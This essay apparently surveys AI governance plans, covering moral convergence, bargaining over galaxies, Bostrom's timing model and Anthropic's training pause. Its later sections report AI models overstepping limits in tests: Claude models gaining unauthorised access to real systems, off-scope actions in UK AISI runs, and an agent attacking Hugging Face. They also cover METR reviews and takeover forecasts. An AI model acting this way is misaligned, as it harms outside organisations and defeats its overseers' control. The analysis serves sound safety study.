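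People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but because these things are useful for almost any purpose, the agreement reveals little about what people would want once they had plenty of all three. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they desire both want a cure for malaria, but with enough technology they would want very different lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to two walkers who set off from the same spot in different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

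Past moral progress is also weaker evidence than it looks. Modern people were always likely to prefer modern values, since they grew up with them. Much of the progress also came from groups who campaigned for themselves, which some victims can't do. Chickens, which people kill at a rate of about 200 million a day, can't campaign, and digital minds trained not to ask for rights couldn't either.

Superintelligent advice would help only people who wanted to hear it, and politicians today mostly choose advisers who share their outlook. People might also reject a conclusion that they would have accepted after a million years of thought, just as a Sumerian priest would have struggled to see why online privacy matters.

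People might become more generous as they get richer and run out of things to buy for themselves, but so far this hasn't happened much. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. Very rich people might also keep wanting more for themselves, such as more galaxies.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is doubtful whether or not moral realism is true. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to follow them. If there are none, nothing leads people with different starting points to the same answer. Even two people who decided to maximise happiness would still have to agree on which experiences, in which kinds of mind, are best.

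This is a good case against expecting complete agreement. But someone who thinks an ordinary pleasant utopia would have most of the value of a near-best future can be content with the agreement people already have.

### A trade between two views of the universe

People who never agree may still be able to make a bargain. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges after which both sides think that the world is better or that they have met their obligations better. In one example, Greg cares more about animals and Paul cares more about poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Greg gives money to an anti-poverty charity.

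Moorhouse and MacAskill expect much larger gains in the future, because different groups will want different parts of the universe. Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies within reach (the real number is nearer ten billion) and two groups who score every outcome from 0 to 100. The Homebodies give 99 points to a free and happy human society in the Milky Way and one point to the other 999 galaxies combined. The Expanders want as many happy lives as possible and don't mind where, so each galaxy is worth 0.1 points to them. The Homebodies have 90% of the power, and without a deal they get 90% of every galaxy and the Expanders get 10%.

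| Arrangement | Homebodies' score | Expanders' score |
|---|---|---|
| No deal: every galaxy divided 90 to 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Homebodies take the Milky Way, Expanders take the rest | 99 | 99.9 |
| Homebodies take the Milky Way and 800 other galaxies | 99.8 | 19.9 |

The deal in the second row gives both groups almost everything they want, although the Expanders began with only a tenth of the power. But the Homebodies might hold out for the deal in the third row. They would gain less than one point from the extra galaxies, while the Expanders would lose 80. The Expanders would still do better than with no deal, so a trade can benefit both groups and still waste most of the possible gain.

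The example works because the Homebodies are easy to satisfy. Suppose the larger group instead wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with monuments to its founder. Any galaxy one group gains is then one the other loses, so dividing the galaxies differently can't help both. The groups could share some galaxies, with monuments and happy lives side by side, but this helps only if each group thinks a shared galaxy is more than half as good as one of its own. If a shared galaxy is 80% as good, they could share 400 and leave 600 to the monument builders, for scores of 92 and 32 instead of 90 and 10.

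Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that insatiable views like these will become more common as people get richer and satisfy their ordinary wants. A bargain may therefore be easier to reach early, which is another reason not to postpone every deal. They also point out that people with similar values can have less to trade than people with very different ones. Two believers who think worship matters most, but who worship different gods, may each find it easier to strike a deal with an environmentalist than with each other.

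### Threats, rulers and majorities

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Someone who wanted the Expanders' galaxies could threaten to fill a few others with suffering unless the Expanders handed theirs over. MacAskill estimates in draft work that bad things such as suffering should count for 4 to 10 times as much as good things. At 10 times, the future would lose 11% of its value if people carried out threats in 1% of the galaxies, and all of its value if they did so in one galaxy out of eleven. At 4 times, it would lose all of its value if they did so in one galaxy out of five.

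A threat that nobody carries out can also do harm, because the victim may give in. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people with good values would be less willing to make threats, and so would lose resources to those who did. They have no solution and say they haven't looked into the subject much. Little public research exists, partly because explaining how extortion works could encourage it. The lack of a solution to extortion is a serious gap in the case for trade, since the technology that would let AIs enforce contracts could also make threats believable.

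Concentrated power is also an obstacle because a small group is less likely to include anyone who would reach the right moral view after reflection. If one person in a thousand would reach it, ten rulers chosen at random have about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a million people would almost certainly include many. The chance is probably lower for real rulers, who are not a random sample.

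Majority rule isn't a complete answer either. The Homebodies could vote to ban the Expanders' way of life in every galaxy while giving up almost nothing themselves. A minority can trade only if it has property or a veto that the majority can't take away.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a rough calculation to argue against seeking as much power as possible for yourself in case other people never come to share your values. A typical person might have a billionth of the world's power, and even a hundredfold increase would give them very little influence over the future. If people's values do tend to converge, the future is worth much more, and a person can do more good by improving everyone's prospects. This argument should persuade most readers, but it is less likely to persuade the head of a leading AI company, who starts with much more than a billionth of the world's power and may have a real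 chance of multiplying it.

### Advisers, expiry dates and claims in space

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes speeding up the development of AIs that help people deliberate by checking facts, making forecasts, advising officials and brokering deals. There is some evidence that they could help. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. But an AI this persuasive could presumably also convince people of false beliefs. In diplomacy, two AI negotiators could share their countries' secrets with each other, work out a deal and then forget everything except its terms.

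MacAskill thinks governments are more likely to use AI advice too little than too much, because privacy and procurement rules keep officials from using the best models. He suggests an independent agency that would rate models on whether they improve their users' judgement. He would also like donors to pay for AIs to study the big strategic questions as soon as the AIs are good enough.

The character of the AI advisers would matter too. MacAskill would like AIs that are uncertain about morality, keep trying to find out what is good, and challenge their users when necessary. He doubts companies will build them, because companies want models that give predictable answers and avoid controversy. People would also find it harder to correct an AI that acted on its own idea of the good. During a period of reflection, though, an AI could challenge people without having authority to act.

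MacAskill favours expiry dates for major laws. These would matter more if AIs could enforce an agreement forever, even after everyone who signed it had come to regret it. They would also deal with Hanson's fear that the period of reflection would never end. A small group can keep a ban in place if lifting it requires consensus, but can end it if renewing it requires consensus. Requiring consensus for renewal suits laws about AIs' rights, which people could pass again a year later, but it is much riskier for a ban on interstellar travel, because nobody could call back ships that left during a lapse.

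MacAskill expects the default rule for resources in space to be "seizers keepers", and whoever settled a star system first could probably defend it indefinitely. He suggests adding a clause to new space laws and treaties making travel beyond the Solar System, or claims to anything there, conditional on international agreement. Limits on using resources inside the Solar System could take effect later, for instance when the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's.

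MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little opposition, since most officials assume that settling other stars is very far off. But governments that accepted it for that reason might ignore it once the resources were within reach. He also has no answer yet to how people should eventually divide the galaxies, or whether digital people and future generations should get a share.

### How would anyone know when to stop?

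Ord wanted people to be "sufficiently confident" about the broad shape of what they were aiming for before each irreversible step. But confidence is a poor test of readiness if people misjudge their own abilities. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realise how bad they are. They could therefore feel ready centuries too early. AI advisers might not help if their developers had trained them to sound certain.

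*For A Deep Reflection* makes a general argument for more reflection. People are unlikely to be doing exactly the right amount now, so anyone who doesn't want more should probably want less. This may convince people who doubt that reflection is useful, but it doesn't help them decide when to stop.

Ord's order of phases, with safety before reflection, is another difficulty. *Long reflection*, a reference article on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that measures to reduce existential risk can close off options. For example, a worldwide surveillance system built to prevent engineered plagues might be impossible to dismantle. People would then have to do some of their reflecting before they were safe. Forethought's approach of considering whether each decision can wait handles this better than a plan that leaves all reflection until safety is achieved.

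Moorhouse and MacAskill don't expect reflection to bring people to agreement, which would be the most natural sign that they had reflected enough. If they are right, the reflection would have to end in a settlement. Groups with different values could consult different AI advisers, and settle once their views had mostly stopped changing from year to year and each group preferred the proposed deal to more waiting. Outsiders could check both conditions without knowing which group was right. But this test would miss anyone excluded from the negotiations, possibly including most of the digital minds the settlement would govern.

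## Objections to every plan: the cost of delay and the safety of interim AI

Every plan described so far would delay at least some of the benefits that advanced AI could bring. About 170,000 people die every day, so roughly 1.2 billion would die during a twenty-year ban like ControlAI's, some of them from diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how much delay is justified despite these losses.

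He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient, but without it the disease eventually will. The patient can wait for a more skilful surgeon, but each month of waiting risks a fatal heart attack.

### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting standpoint. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, he expects medicine to reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch superintelligence today or never, launching would increase the average person's life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%.

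People can also wait while safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ the yearly risk of death afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk of catastrophe. By Bostrom's equations, the best time to launch is when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year (*r* ≈ 0.105), the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying of something else during that year and missing a launch that had an 81% chance of success, so waiting also lowers their chance of benefiting by about two points. If the risk today is 50%, the options compare as follows.

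| Launch | Chance that it kills everyone | Expected years left for the average person |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 700 |
| After 9.4 years | 18.6% | 910 |
| After 20 years | 6.1% | 813 |
| Never | 0% | 40 |

Even by this measure, waiting 20 years is better than launching now. But if today's risk is 20%, the best wait is about eight months, and the average person would lose more than 270 expected years of life by waiting 20 years. For someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if built today, as MIRI's leaders do, the best wait is about 16 years. The model is therefore a much stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a long delay.

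### What the answer depends on

The best time to launch superintelligence depends heavily on how fast safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. If the risk is 50% today and research removes only 1% of it each year, people should launch at once, because waiting would achieve so little. If research removes half the risk each year, they should wait 3.9 years, which is less than at the 10% rate because the work is finished sooner. Long waits make sense only when progress is fairly slow but still fast enough to justify waiting.

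Impatience usually makes the best wait longer, because most of the benefit of superintelligence lies centuries ahead, while the danger comes immediately. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the best wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years when the initial risk is 20%, and from 9.4 years to 11.3 when it is 50%. But if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, impatient people want to reach it sooner, and the 11.3-year wait falls to 6.7 years. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, and when Bostrom allows for this dislike of risk, the waits lengthen again.

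Better ordinary medicine would make delay less harmful. If bounded AI doubled the average person's remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the best delay, starting from a 50% risk, would rise from 9.4 years to about 15. This supports Aguirre's proposal to use AI tools to speed up medicine while superintelligence stays off limits. Bostrom accepts the principle but doubts that such tools would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials.

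Bostrom's case for short delays depends most on the assumption that future people don't count. For someone who cares about all possible future generations, the main reason not to wait is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1% a year (an illustrative figure) and research still removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, people should wait until the risk falls below 1%. From a starting risk of 20%, that takes 29 years, compared with eight months under Bostrom's assumption. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be right if future generations count, and he leaves a full analysis of that view for later work. Most authors of phased plans worry about losing humanity's whole future, so they can accept his mathematics and still reject his short delays.

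People alive today would also disagree about when to launch superintelligence. The old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so a government that gave extra weight to the worst off would launch earlier. Bostrom worries that the people making the decision, and their successors, will usually be healthy enough to prefer waiting, so the delay might never end.

Others who feel the cost of delay strongly still want to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He nevertheless calls for slower progress so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would hold back dangerous AI until developers knew with high confidence how to build it safely, which would rule out a launch with an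 18.6% chance of killing everyone.

### Why Bostrom would pause late

Bostrom expects safety research to progress at an uneven rate. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have AGI, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, slower progress for several years, and very slow progress after that.

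A month of waiting therefore improves safety more just after AGI exists than at any earlier time. In many of his scenarios, the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is close to MacAskill's preference for pausing when AIs reach about human level, and nearly the opposite of MIRI's plan to stop well before that.

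In one version of the model, developers also run safety tests during the pause. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so passing one test is weak evidence of safety, but repeated failures identify the worst systems. The best policy is to launch or keep working depending on the results. If ControlAI had tests that people trusted, it could use this rule to decide whether a ban should end after twenty years.

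Bostrom denies that his model supports any particular policy, because a badly run pause could do harm. If people pause too early and nothing happens, they may refuse to pause again when it matters. A ban that exempts national security could move research into the military. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up some of its lead working on safety, because this requires no regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that any such lead is only a few months, which severely limits what the leader can do alone.

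### Six weeks at Anthropic

On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described a delay of this kind. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

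In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be such a serious breach of trust that somebody inside the company would probably expose it.

Even a sincere delay may achieve little. Anthropic postponed one training run by six weeks, but its researchers kept working, with help from the models they already had. Lifland, who helped write Plan A, reported that the AI Futures Project's model estimated that this delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought this was slightly too low.

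Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait for every new model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The delays add up because every new model has its own wait, but each wait slows progress only a little because the previous model is only slightly worse.

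Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently support its estimates. Still, both sets of figures fall far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and he likens a 14-day wait to slowing to 85.

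### Why a coordinated halt is different

If a company three months ahead of its rivals stops all work for a year while they carry on, it delays the technology by at most three months, because by then a rival will have built what it would have built. If every company stops, the delay is about a year. A company that pauses alone for longer than its lead leaves the decision about whether to build the technology to its rivals.

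A company's incentives also differ between halting alone and halting with everybody else. One commenter on the Anthropic announcement imagined that things would go well 80% of the time if Anthropic built powerful AI quickly, and 60% of the time if somebody else did. On those invented odds, Anthropic would double the chance of disaster from 20% to 40% by stopping alone. A halt that covered everybody would remove this reason for Anthropic to keep going.

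Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants an international agreement. Meanwhile, he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. An American slowdown might also slow China somewhat. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced algorithms to steal. Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", though he supports coordination with China on safety.

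The estimate of two or three days is therefore poor evidence about *A Narrow Path* or Plan A, which would restrict every major developer for years. It is a better warning against plans that only stop large training runs, since algorithms would keep improving under a cap. Short pauses may also be useful as practice. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks after its agent attacked Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), so two leading companies have now shown that they can stop a training run without being legally required to.

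### When test limits fail

Most of these plans give AI useful work during the interim phase. Under Plan A, AIs as capable as human geniuses would do alignment research, and Bostrom's late pause would keep a finished AGI in the laboratory for months or years. In his model, all the risk of an AI catastrophe comes at launch, but in 2026 several AIs caused trouble while people were still testing them.

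Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In each case, an outside partner had built the test, and Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

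In an earlier statement, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. The second fault is especially a problem for phased plans. Arbital argued for task-directed AI on the grounds that a system with a limited job has no reason to do much else, but these models did harm while doing limited jobs.

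The models got out through access that people had left open, so the incidents are not breakouts of the kind that *A Narrow Path* would ban. The tests also asked the models to attack computer systems without the usual safeguards, so ordinary users would be much less likely to see such behaviour. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

That number is less reassuring than it sounds, because in most of those transcripts the model probably had no internet access and so could not have done the same. A test by the UK AI Security Institute better shows how often a model oversteps when it can. The institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope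 that affected real people and organisations. The test covered only one model and one hacking challenge.

The proof of containment that Plan A requires would also have to cover mistakes by the people who set up the container.

### Safety that depends on weakness

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models had a low chance of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if one appeared.

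This was a fairly light review based only on Anthropic's internal report. But if METR is right, the models will become less safe as they improve, unless alignment and safeguards improve as well. Anthropic itself says its argument is limited by the possibility that dangerous abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The abilities that would make AI useful for alignment research would also help it build a more powerful successor, so an interim phase could lose its main safeguard just when its AIs became helpful.

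This problem is worse for plans that rely on general agents than for plans that could use systems that only prove theorems. MIRI can cite METR's finding as support for stopping at today's abilities or below. Stopping there wouldn't work for Plan A, because its alignment research depends on much more capable AIs.

### If AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject an assumption behind all these disputes. They describe AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet, that may transform society, but over decades. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and that this control will make up a growing share of human work.

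"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning methods into products and getting people to use them. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electric generators, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around electric power. One AI tool for detecting sepsis did well in testing but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Such failures make people cautious, and regulators already require caution in dangerous fields.

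If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, delay would do less harm than Bostrom thinks, because no launch would suddenly give everyone 1,400 years of life. There would also be little reason to arrange a halt, since society would adapt as the technology spread. They warn that drastic measures to contain a superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, much as Ammann now wants to do at ARIA.

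Some of this year's findings and fixes support them, and none of these required a treaty or a new science of intelligence. Anthropic's four incidents began with an ordinary configuration mistake, and the UK institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests. METR judged the present risk of catastrophe to be low.

Other evidence is harder to fit into their account. They expect AI's risks to come mainly from deployment, but the affected organisations weren't using Claude. The obstacles to adoption they describe also matter much less inside an AI company, which can use a new model for research as soon as it exists. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on short research tasks between March and October.

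Some forecasters now expect events to move much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who once argued that a human in the loop added little safety, now sees a danger of AI takeover within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz also lists many sceptics, and Christiano's forecast is not evidence that he is right. But even if AI companies lost control of their research agents next year, hospitals and law firms could still take decades to change, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.
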